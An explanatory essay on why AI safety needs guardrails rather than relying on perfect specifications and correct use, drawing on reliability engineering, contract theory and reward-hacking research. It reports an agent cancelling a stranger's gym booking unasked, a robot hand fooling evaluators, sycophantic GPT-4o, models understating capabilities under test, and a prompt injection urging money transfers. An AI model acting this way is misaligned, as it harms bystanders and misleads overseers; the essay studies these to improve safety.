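# Guardrails versus perfect specification: why AI safety cannot rely on flawless design and correct use

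## The argument and its premises

In engineering, a guardrail or protective measure is a part of a product, or of its surroundings, that limits harm when the design is wrong or someone uses the product badly. Examples include the relief valve on a gas tank and the cover over a saw blade. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use "guardrail" for the filters, permission checks and monitors they put around their systems. The case for having them comes from safety engineering.

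1. Makers err, both in what they specify and in what they build.
2. Among many users, some will make mistakes and some will misuse the product on purpose.
3. Nobody can bring either rate to zero, or show that it is zero.
4. A protection that depends neither on a correct design nor on correct use still limits the harm.

The conclusion is that a product able to do serious damage needs such protections.

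Premises 1 to 3 establish only that failures will happen. Premise 4 is harder to defend because people also design and build the guardrail, so premise 1 seems to apply to it too.

### Terms

A specification states what a system should and should not do. It can take the form of written rules, a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour during training) or training examples. Engineers use validation to check that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs, and verification to check that the system matches the specification. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, summarises these as "did I build the right system?" and "did I build the system right?" A product can pass verification and still hurt someone, because the specification left something out.

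A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. This is a hazard even though no one has been hurt yet, and often no one will be. Risk is the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains once all protective measures are in place.

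A classifier is a model that sorts an input or output into categories, here "allowed" and "blocked". It can err by blocking a harmless case (a false positive) or by allowing a harmful one (a false negative). An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service.

### A model and the system around it

A language model begins as a network of connected nodes, with adjustable numbers called weights that set the strength of each connection. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that deep learning differs from ordinary software in that nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions. Later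 rounds of training make the model more likely to give useful answers and to refuse some requests. The developer then places the model inside a larger system with a user interface, standing instructions, content filters and, for an agent, tools and the permissions to use them.

Controls can be intrinsic to the model, such as refusals learned in training, or extrinsic, acting from outside on what the model receives or does. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes the usual extrinsic controls: lists of banned phrases, classifiers, a second model that judges the output, and monitors that inspect each action of an agent and can stop the run.

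The distinction matters because the model often lacks the facts that separate a good use from a bad one. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a request for an essay, which looks the same whether or not it is a pupil's homework. It also compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The surrounding system may have more of the relevant facts. For example, a booking service has a record of who holds each reservation.

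### Why errors will come

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The booking service did not check whether a caller had the right to cancel someone else's reservation, and the agent tested that weakness by removing the first person on the waitlist, which moved the man up to third. He had never told the agent to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation.

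This story illustrates both halves of premise 1. The request was an incomplete specification, since it set a goal but no limit on the means, and the booking service had a plain construction fault. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), a review of real failures, found that safety problems are often most pronounced in engineering work, from task design to maintenance. Faults there are easy to neglect in favour of theoretical problems. Language models lack a complete specification from the start. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, developers train these models on a low-level objective such as predicting the next token, rather than building them line by line to a full description of their behaviour. Verification therefore has no complete document to check the model against.

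Premise 2 rests more on the number of users than on a low opinion of them. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023) describes an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident. Everyone blamed the pilots until someone fixed the problem by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Wentworth argues that the users of any widely available product will, with a probability close to 100%, include people who are tired, distracted or not very bright, and also people who mean harm.

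If uses are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a hazardous error, the chance of at least one error in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% after a thousand uses, 63% after a million, and above 99.99% after ten million. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, so one use each at that rate would produce about a thousand hazardous errors.

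A maker cannot feasibly test a system for long enough to prove that its failure rate is negligible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testing a single copy would take over 1.1 million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

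Airliners do meet targets of that order, because their engineers combine testing with a close understanding of the design, according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). If testers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about even odds of another *n* hours without one. If engineers are already 95% confident from a close study of the design that it contains no faults, the same *n* hours let them expect about 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine-learned components, whose inner workings are opaque. Premise 3 therefore applies more strongly to AI than to aircraft.

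Developers can partly get around the limits of small trials by forecasting rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same worry, that a model may behave safely in a small trial but reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. The paper estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolates from the highest estimates. Its forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries. This method helps a developer estimate a failure rate and patch some failures early, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

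Formal proof can show that software does exactly what its specification requires, and for small programs this is an exception to premise 3. But the proof is only as reliable as the specification and the assumptions about the software's environment, so premise 1 still applies.

### Why a guardrail can work when the design has failed

*Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make it less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas above a set pressure prevents dangerous pressure from building up, even in a tank with thinner walls. The valve opens whether the excess pressure comes from a design error, a faulty pump or a careless operator.

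The valve can stick. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a fire suppression system likewise reduces one hazard but introduces another, its own failure. The usual remedy is to keep the protective parts separate from the rest of the product and as small and simple as possible, so that only a few components need the highest level of scrutiny. This answers the worry that a guardrail is just one more fallible design. The tank's designer has to get many things right, while the valve's designer has to get right only one pressure limit and a mechanism that responds to it. Premise 4 therefore depends on the protection having a much narrower specification than the product.

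*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) suggests that developers of AI agents can fairly often find a narrow guardrail. It examined the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that simple rules outside the model could enforce 74% of them, for example by checking a request before a tool carries it out. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, so the exact figure deserves some caution. They also found that the benchmark tools often lacked even basic checks, such as one against cancelling a flight that has already flown, and left the matter to the model.

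Text is harder to guard. Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce any finite string and a guard, meaning any computer program that blocks or passes each output. They prove that a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against any program that would do harm when run. A guard strict enough to block every output forbidden by that rule must also block infinitely many permitted ones. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can still enforce a ban on named actions exactly. Premise 4 is therefore best supported where the harm is an action that a plain rule can name. A guardrail against harm that lies in the meaning of a text will make errors, and its value depends on how many.

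### The arithmetic

A simple model puts the premises together:

**expected harm = number of uses × chance of a hazardous error or misuse × chance that the protection then fails × size of the harm**

Suppose a product is used a million times, one use in a thousand involves a hazardous error or misuse, and each resulting accident costs $10,000. Without any protection, every such error or misuse causes an accident. The maker can improve the design tenfold, add a guardrail that fails one time in ten, or do both.

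| | Chance of error or misuse | Chance that protection fails | Accidents | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Better design | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | $1 million |
| Guardrail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | $1 million |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | $100,000 |

The two gains multiply, so together they cut the harm a hundredfold. Even a guardrail that is wrong 10% of the time reduces harm here as much as a tenfold improvement in the whole design, and it is often far easier to achieve. But whichever measure is added second saves only $900,000, while the first saves $9 million.

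This result holds only if the guardrail's failure rate stays at one in ten after the design improves, and it may not. Better design tends to remove the obvious errors, and the guardrail may also miss the ones that remain. If it misses half of them, 50 accidents remain and the combined gain is twentyfold. Butler and Finelli similarly warn that when redundant programs have very low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that they fail independently. Defence in depth, the practice of arranging several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail, depends on this condition.

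The model fits deliberate misuse even less well. A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that he had treated negligence and malice alike, although a malicious user is an intelligent adversary who can react to the design. Under the model, an attacker who gets ten independent tries at a guardrail that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting through, and one who gets 22 tries has a 90% chance. Users still get harmful outputs from AI systems by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A failure rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to attacks. The commenter added that malice can do practically unlimited damage, in which case the last factor in the formula is not a fixed amount either.

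### What the argument does not claim

Careful design keeps its full value because it has its own factor in the formula. The formula does not guarantee that any given guardrail works, since the guardrail's chance of failure may be close to 1. Guardrails also have drawbacks that the formula leaves out. If the guardrail in the table also blocked 1% of harmless uses, it would block about 10,000 of them to prevent 900 accidents. Some of those blocks could themselves cause harm because, as Amer and colleagues argue, the blocked material may include a warning or remedy that someone needed.

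Some risks are not worth guarding against. Wentworth uses the old case of a steam railway whose sparks sometimes set fire to a farmer's crops. If the trains create far more value than the fires destroy, it can be sensible to keep running them and pay for the crops. Similarly, a $2 million guardrail is not worth buying if the maker's improved design has already reduced the expected harm to $1 million. The word "serious" in the conclusion therefore reflects a judgement about costs, which the four premises do not supply.

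Bloomfield and Rushby call the rival view the "trustworthiness" perspective: assurance should come from the AI itself, through careful training, testing and examination of the model. They favour guarding AI components with simpler and better understood ones, but accept that many systems need both approaches. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, must itself use AI to see the road.

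## Why a complete and correct specification cannot be assumed

A specification records only part of what a product's maker wants. Engineers build or train the system to match it, and testers check the system against it, so anything missing from the specification is likely to be missing from both the system and the tests. This makes specification errors harder to catch than construction errors, and they are very common in the industries that have counted them.

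### Errors in ordinary software

For *Out of control* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work, studied 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs machines and industrial plants. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents. Changes after the system entered service accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%. The sample is small, with 15 incidents attributed to specification, and the analysis dates from the 1995 edition, although HSE maintained in 2003 that the findings still applied.

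Spacecraft engineers have kept more detailed records. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examines the software errors that teams found while assembling and testing the Voyager and Galileo probes. Lutz counted 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each, she asked what the program did wrong, what human mistake caused it, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake likely.

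In about half the cases, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The main human cause was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases nobody had identified the requirement at all. Faults between components usually came from poor communication between teams, often between the programmers and the systems engineers. Errors that did not affect safety more often began later, in the design phase.

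The teams found all of these errors before launch, so testing can catch a faulty specification. It probably did so here because the software was run with real hardware and other teams' components, which were not built on the same assumptions. NASA (2013) gave a similar account of a spacecraft software review, in which most of 130 root causes came from misunderstanding a function or interface rather than from coding errors.

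Some gaps in a specification go unnoticed until the product is in use. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. She judged that additional code could have prevented 40% of them, including the failure of Mars Polar Lander, whose software misread a signal as touchdown and shut down the landing engine too early. Only 16% of the 55 incidents were programming mistakes in the traditional sense, and none came from a faulty compiler or operating system. Prokop also judged that in 16% of the incidents, nobody could have learned the missing fact beforehand with reasonable effort.

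Prokop acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and rely on hindsight. She thinks more detailed requirements could have averted many of these errors, but the requirements engineers write in practice are far less detailed. For example, F-22 fighters had a software failure in 2007 when they crossed the international date line. Prokop suggests that a test under realistic flying conditions might have been a better way to find the problem than a requirement that the software handle the date line.

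### Why nobody writes a complete contract

More effort would close some of these gaps, but economists who study contracts have good reasons to think it would not close all of them. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. People do not write such contracts because they cannot foresee every circumstance and drafting terms for remote ones costs more than it is worth. Some things that matter, such as whether an employee used good judgement, are also too hard to describe or to prove in court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies these reasons to AI.

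A reward function has the same problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, with a vase standing in its path. If the reward function does not mention the vase, the robot gains nothing by going round it. A removal worker whose contract does not mention the vase still goes round it, because custom and law supply the missing term. A worker who smashed the vase could not use the contract's omission as a defence. Human contracts can therefore be incomplete and still work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some equivalent way of filling the gaps.

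This argument is weaker against present systems than it was against those of 2018. A language model has learned from human writing and could probably explain why nobody wants the vase broken, so the designer no longer has to list every such norm. But a system can have information about a norm and still not act on it. For example, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation could very likely have explained why people object to that.

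Contract theory also predicts that if an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers will shift effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get higher scores but less curious students. A flat wage can therefore be better than a strong bonus on one measured task. Training an AI system to maximise a score is like paying it a very strong bonus, so the system may neglect whatever the score leaves out.

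### What happens when a system optimises an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an agent whose goal, called the proxy, counts only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so once none are wasted, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. The agent need not be hostile to those attributes. It lowers them because they use resources that could raise the proxy.

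Suppose the true value of an outcome is √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* share a budget of 100, but the proxy includes only √*a*. The agent starts at *a* = 20.

| *a* | *b* | Proxy (√*a*) | True value (√*a* + √*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The proxy and the true value rise together up to *a* = 50, so anyone who checked the system only in that range would conclude that the proxy was good. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, slowly at first and then steeply. More than a quarter of the drop from 13.4 to 10 comes from moving the last unit. The agent cannot tell from the proxy that it should stop at 50, because the reason to stop depends on *b*, which the proxy leaves out.

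The loss in this example is limited because √*b* cannot go below zero. If the true value were log *a* + log *b*, it would fall without limit as *b* approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the exact conditions under which endlessly optimising any incomplete proxy makes the true value arbitrarily low. Roughly, a shortage of an omitted attribute must do more harm than gains in other attributes can offset.

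Crude limits would have prevented the damage in the table. Keeping *b* at 20 or above keeps the true value at 13.4 or more, but someone has to think of *b* first. Capping the rise in *a* at 60 gives the same protection even if nobody has thought of *b*, though whoever sets the cap has to guess the number. Guardrails of the second type are useful because they limit how far the system can go wrong in ways nobody specified.

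The theorem's assumptions do not always hold. In practice, some desirable qualities improve together. For example, a more accurate answer may also be clearer, so rewarding only accuracy may also improve clarity. Developers also stop training at some point. The theorem is best read as a warning about strong optimisation, and it becomes more relevant as systems get better at pursuing their goals.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues studied whether a proxy reward can be incomplete but harmless. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward ever lowers the expected true reward. They prove that, when the system may choose any policy (any rule for acting, including ones that act partly at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if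 one of the two rewards is constant and so doesn't distinguish between policies.

The reason is geometric. The expected reward of a policy is a weighted sum of how often the policy leads to each situation and action, so each reward function is like an even slope on a map whose points are policies. Suppose the true reward rises due north and the proxy rises north-north-east. These directions are close, but a walker who heads slightly south of due east climbs on the proxy and descends on the true reward. Such a path is impossible only if both slopes face exactly the same direction.

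Skalse and colleagues also found that unhackable proxies exist when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. This supports restricting what a system can do, as well as improving what it aims for. Their main result shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but it doesn't show that training will find that change. Training may instead find one that improves both, as when the agent moves *a* from 20 to 50.

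### What training loses

Developers of language models largely rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than a reward function written by hand. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people judge samples of the model's output, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

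This improves on hand-written goals because people can often recognise a good answer even when they cannot define one. Casper and colleagues agree that the method can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written proxies. But the system is now trained towards a prediction of what certain people approved of, which may differ from what the maker wanted.

Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand trained to grasp an object. The people judging it saw a flat picture of the scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. In another experiment, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed over half of the critical errors. More careful evaluators and better camera angles would help with the robotic hand, but Casper and colleagues classify the missed errors as a fundamental problem with training on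 human feedback, because a reward model cannot reliably learn to penalise errors that evaluators do not notice. They also warn that models can learn to sound confident when they are wrong, since people tend to rate confident answers higher.

### Written rules for language models

Several developers now publish plain-language specifications for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Researchers have begun to test these documents as specifications.

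In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues started with a list of more than 3,000 values that earlier research had extracted from conversations with an AI model. They used pairs of these values to generate over 300,000 requests in which a model could not fully satisfy both, such as a request that sets a business's profits against fairness to its customers. They gave the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

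Models from different companies may disagree because their rules differ, but five of the models came from OpenAI, and the researchers could compare all five with the same published document. If the document settled a case clearly and training had worked, these models should have behaved alike. Where they disagreed strongly, cases in which all five violated the document were 5 to 13 times more common. In such cases, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other and others that allowed several interpretations. For example, an instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicts with an instruction to withhold dangerous help.

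The requests were deliberately difficult, so the 70,000 cases do not give a failure rate for everyday use. The AI models that judged compliance agreed with one another only moderately. Their disagreement is partly evidence that the rules are incomplete, because a rule does not fully specify behaviour if three capable readers cannot agree whether an answer complies with it.

A specification can also lack a rule it needs. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes an invented but realistic case of an assistant at a financial firm that reads news, prepares client briefings and drafts emails for a manager to send. An attacker plants an instruction in a news article, telling any AI that summarises it to recommend an immediate transfer of money to a certain account. The assistant drafts an email with that recommendation, and the busy manager sends it. A simple rule would have stopped this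 by allowing material from the news feed to inform a summary but not to produce a recommendation to act. The firm could have expressed and enforced that rule, but nobody had written it.

Kumar and Jha attribute the problem to the lack of an engineering discipline for writing AI specifications. In the systems they looked at, they found no shared vocabulary, no accepted principles of good design, no standard way to combine specifications from different teams, and few established practices for managing changes. They present this as an impression from reading, not as a structured survey. Better practice would probably help, as it has in other engineering fields. But while the rule about the news feed is as obvious in hindsight as the date line, engineers would still have to find such rules before attackers did.

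### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), is unusually informative because it follows the error through each stage.

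OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the fault entered in training, where the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI explained that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users often like agreement, so their ratings are an incomplete proxy for what they need. The pattern resembles the one in the table above, since some weight on users' approval makes a model more helpful and too much makes it worse.

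The tests then failed to expose the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

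OpenAI was well resourced, had a correct written rule and had discussed the risk internally, but it still shipped the fault. A better test might have caught it, and OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also lists better methods of specifying and measuring this behaviour as a research priority. Those tests should prevent a repeat of this error, but they do not reveal which other properties nobody is measuring yet.

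### How much testing can establish

Even a test that measures the right thing gives limited assurance. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and a tester runs *n* independent trials that represent real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

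| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the tester can rule out | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | above 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | above 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

This method is good enough for many purposes. If one failure in a thousand is tolerable, 3,000 trials without a failure will do, and a developer can run that many on a language model cheaply. The method is impractical where a single failure would be a disaster. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), the conference version of the NASA engineers' argument, also calculates how unreliable a short test would be. If the test ends at the first failure and the pass mark gives a good system a 95% chance of passing, one that fails ten times as often will still pass more than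 half the time. Waiting for three failures would distinguish the two systems far better, but it would take 342 years on average, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered several sources of evidence that software is reliable, including testing, statistical models of how software improves as people fix it, calculations based on a system's structure, and the record of good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but they concluded that the combined evidence does not establish the very low failure rates that the most critical uses require.

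For AI systems, the 3/*n* rule probably gives too low a bound on the failure rate, because its assumptions often don't hold. The trials have to represent real use, but users find new uses and attackers search for the inputs the system handles worst. Testers also have to recognise failures. If they miss half of them, as the people checking summaries did with critical errors, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

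A model may also behave differently during tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes evaluations in which a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities, and treats this as a major practical difficulty for safety testing. If a model behaves well only in tests, more tests of the same type do not tighten the bound on how it behaves elsewhere. The Consensus calls for evaluations that still work under these conditions. For now, a developer cannot assume that a million clean trials represent the model's ordinary behaviour.

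### Can makers correct the specification later?

One reply is that software is easy to change, so a maker can release a product, watch what goes wrong and revise the specification. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which no car manufacturer could do with a faulty brake. The theory also supports this reply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who can update the proxy over time can get better results than one who must set it in advance, and they recommend designing reward functions interactively. In the worked example, a person who checked *b* periodically could change the proxy at *a* = 50.

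Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines 189 critical anomalies that occurred on seven spacecraft after launch. Engineers responded to 44 of them by changing the flight software, and 11 of those changes involved a new requirement. Seven of the 11 dealt with rare events, such as debris that temporarily prevented a spacecraft from determining its position, and four made up for failures or limits in the hardware. None corrected a requirement that had been wrong. Lutz and Mikulski had hoped to find ways to prevent such changes, but found it difficult to see how better work before launch could have done so. Their 2004 paper, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argues that engineers on complex systems keep discovering requirements into deployment and beyond.

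Revision is therefore a normal part of engineering, and the reply is right that a maker does not have to get everything correct at first. But revision depends on several conditions that the maker has to arrange before the failure happens.

Someone has to notice the failure. The spacecraft's operators filed a report whenever the system did something unexpected, whether or not it counted as a defect. ChatGPT users noticed the flattery quickly because millions saw it at once. A rare failure that harms one isolated person, who may not realise the software was to blame, can go unreported for much longer.

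The developer also needs to reach every copy. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight. If it has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and it cannot make people switch to a better version. The Singapore Consensus describes the spread of risks from published weights as irreversible.

The correction also has to be sound. In HSE's sample, a fifth of the incidents were caused mainly by changes made after the system had gone into service. Two of the 44 software changes that Lutz and Mikulski counted dealt with earlier patches that were incorrect. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was also an update.

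Repeated correction also doesn't eliminate failures quickly. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. Over six versions, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. The early faults were easy to find because they caused failures constantly, but each later one took longer to appear. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours, even for a slow program that handles one input a minute. Finding the last of these faults would take around 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times the normal speed.

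An AI service used a billion times a day could process 22 billion inputs in about three weeks. Wide release can therefore reveal rare faults much faster, but it does so by exposing users to them. That is acceptable when a failure means an annoying answer, but much less so when it means a drained bank account or a death. The makers of Mars Climate Orbiter also learned from their confusion of metric and imperial units, but only after they had lost the spacecraft.

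Revising a specification when gaps appear is safest if something limits the harm in the meantime. In six of the incidents that Lutz and Mikulski studied, the anomaly triggered the spacecraft's safe mode or another fault-protection response. Engineers then identified the missing requirement and added it while the spacecraft could still receive the update.

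## Why correct use cannot be assumed

Spacecraft have small teams of trained operators who follow written procedures. Most products go to people who have not been selected or trained to use them, so a product can cause harm even when its specification is complete and the maker has met it exactly.

Safety engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and a chair maker who ignores this may sell chairs that tip over. The maker is often in the best position to prevent the harm, even though the word "misuse" can suggest that the problem belongs to the user alone. Who should pay for the harm is a separate question for the law.

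### Four kinds of improper use

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason classified unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip or a lapse, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong button (a slip) or forgetting a step (a lapse). In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan was wrong, often because they misunderstood the product. In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule, usually to save time or effort and without wanting any harm. Reason treated sabotage separately because a saboteur also wants the damage.

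| Improper use | With a car | With an AI agent | Protection that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake | Pasting a customer list into the wrong window | Controls that are hard to confuse, and a way to undo |
| Mistaken belief | Expecting the car to brake for a parked fire engine | Assuming the agent will ask before it deletes files | Behaviour that matches what users expect |
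| Deliberate shortcut | Tricking the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel | Turning off approval requests to save time | Checks that are hard to defeat and cost little effort |
| Malice | Using the car as a weapon | Using the agent to break into a company's network | Limits on access and on the damage one user can do |

One protection rarely covers every kind of error and misuse. An "Are you sure?" box shown before an agent deletes a folder will catch some slips. But it won't stop a user who wrongly believes the folder is a spare copy, a user in a hurry who clicks yes without reading, or a thief who has taken over the account. A backup would let honest users recover the folder whatever their error, but the thief may delete the backup too.

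The categories also overlap. A driver who looks at a phone because the car seems to steer itself is taking a shortcut based on a mistaken belief about the car.

### Slips and the landing-gear lever

Wentworth's example of the aircraft levers is a classic slip, in which crews retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis had to find out in 1943 why crews of three American aircraft, the P-47, B-17 and B-25, so often did this after landing. He noticed that on the C-47, a transport aircraft, the two controls were not side by side and worked differently, and that its copilots never made the error.

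The quick wartime fix was to attach the small wheel that Wentworth mentions to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control. According to Roscoe, crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels by mistake, and the two shapes became standard worldwide after the war.

Roscoe wrote largely from memory, and other accounts differ. The Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* mentions only the B-17. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, an online discussion among aviation enthusiasts, one contributor checked wartime drawings and found that B-17s from the E model on had a guard over the landing-gear switch. The same contributor thought that the P-47's levers were too different to confuse and that the B-25 was the most likely candidate, but had looked only briefly at those two aircraft. It is therefore uncertain which aircraft had the problem in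 1943 and whether the new shapes ended it completely.

Experiments from the same period give better evidence that shape matters. In a chapter of *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947), edited by Paul Fitts, Joseph Weitz describes tests in which people pulled one of four handles according to a pattern of lights. Weitz then rearranged the handles. When the handles all looked alike, errors rose sharply and stayed above those of a comparison group for the rest of the session. When each handle kept its own shape and colour, rearranging the handles caused no significant increase in errors.

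In a further experiment, Weitz hid the handles behind a screen so that people had to find them by touch. Distinct shapes still improved performance overall, but moving the handles now made performance considerably worse even when the shapes were distinct. Pilots watching the runway are in a similar position, so shaped knobs probably didn't prevent every slip.

Using the wrong control was a common error among pilots. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a postwar newspaper report, describes an air force study in which this mistake made up half of all the errors that flyers reported. The problem also occurs outside cockpits. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) put the same questions to car drivers and computer users and found that the two groups made very similar errors with their controls.

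### Relying on pilots to react

Manufacturers sometimes assume that users will respond correctly when a product fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined one such assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which followed two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when either of two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. In both crashes, a false sensor reading activated it. Pilots could counter each push with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop this permanently, they had to follow a procedure that included cutting power to the motor MCAS used.

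Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and take "immediate action". It therefore rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". These ratings determine how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training must be, so by assuming that pilots would respond correctly, Boeing lowered the level of protection the aircraft had to have in case they did not.

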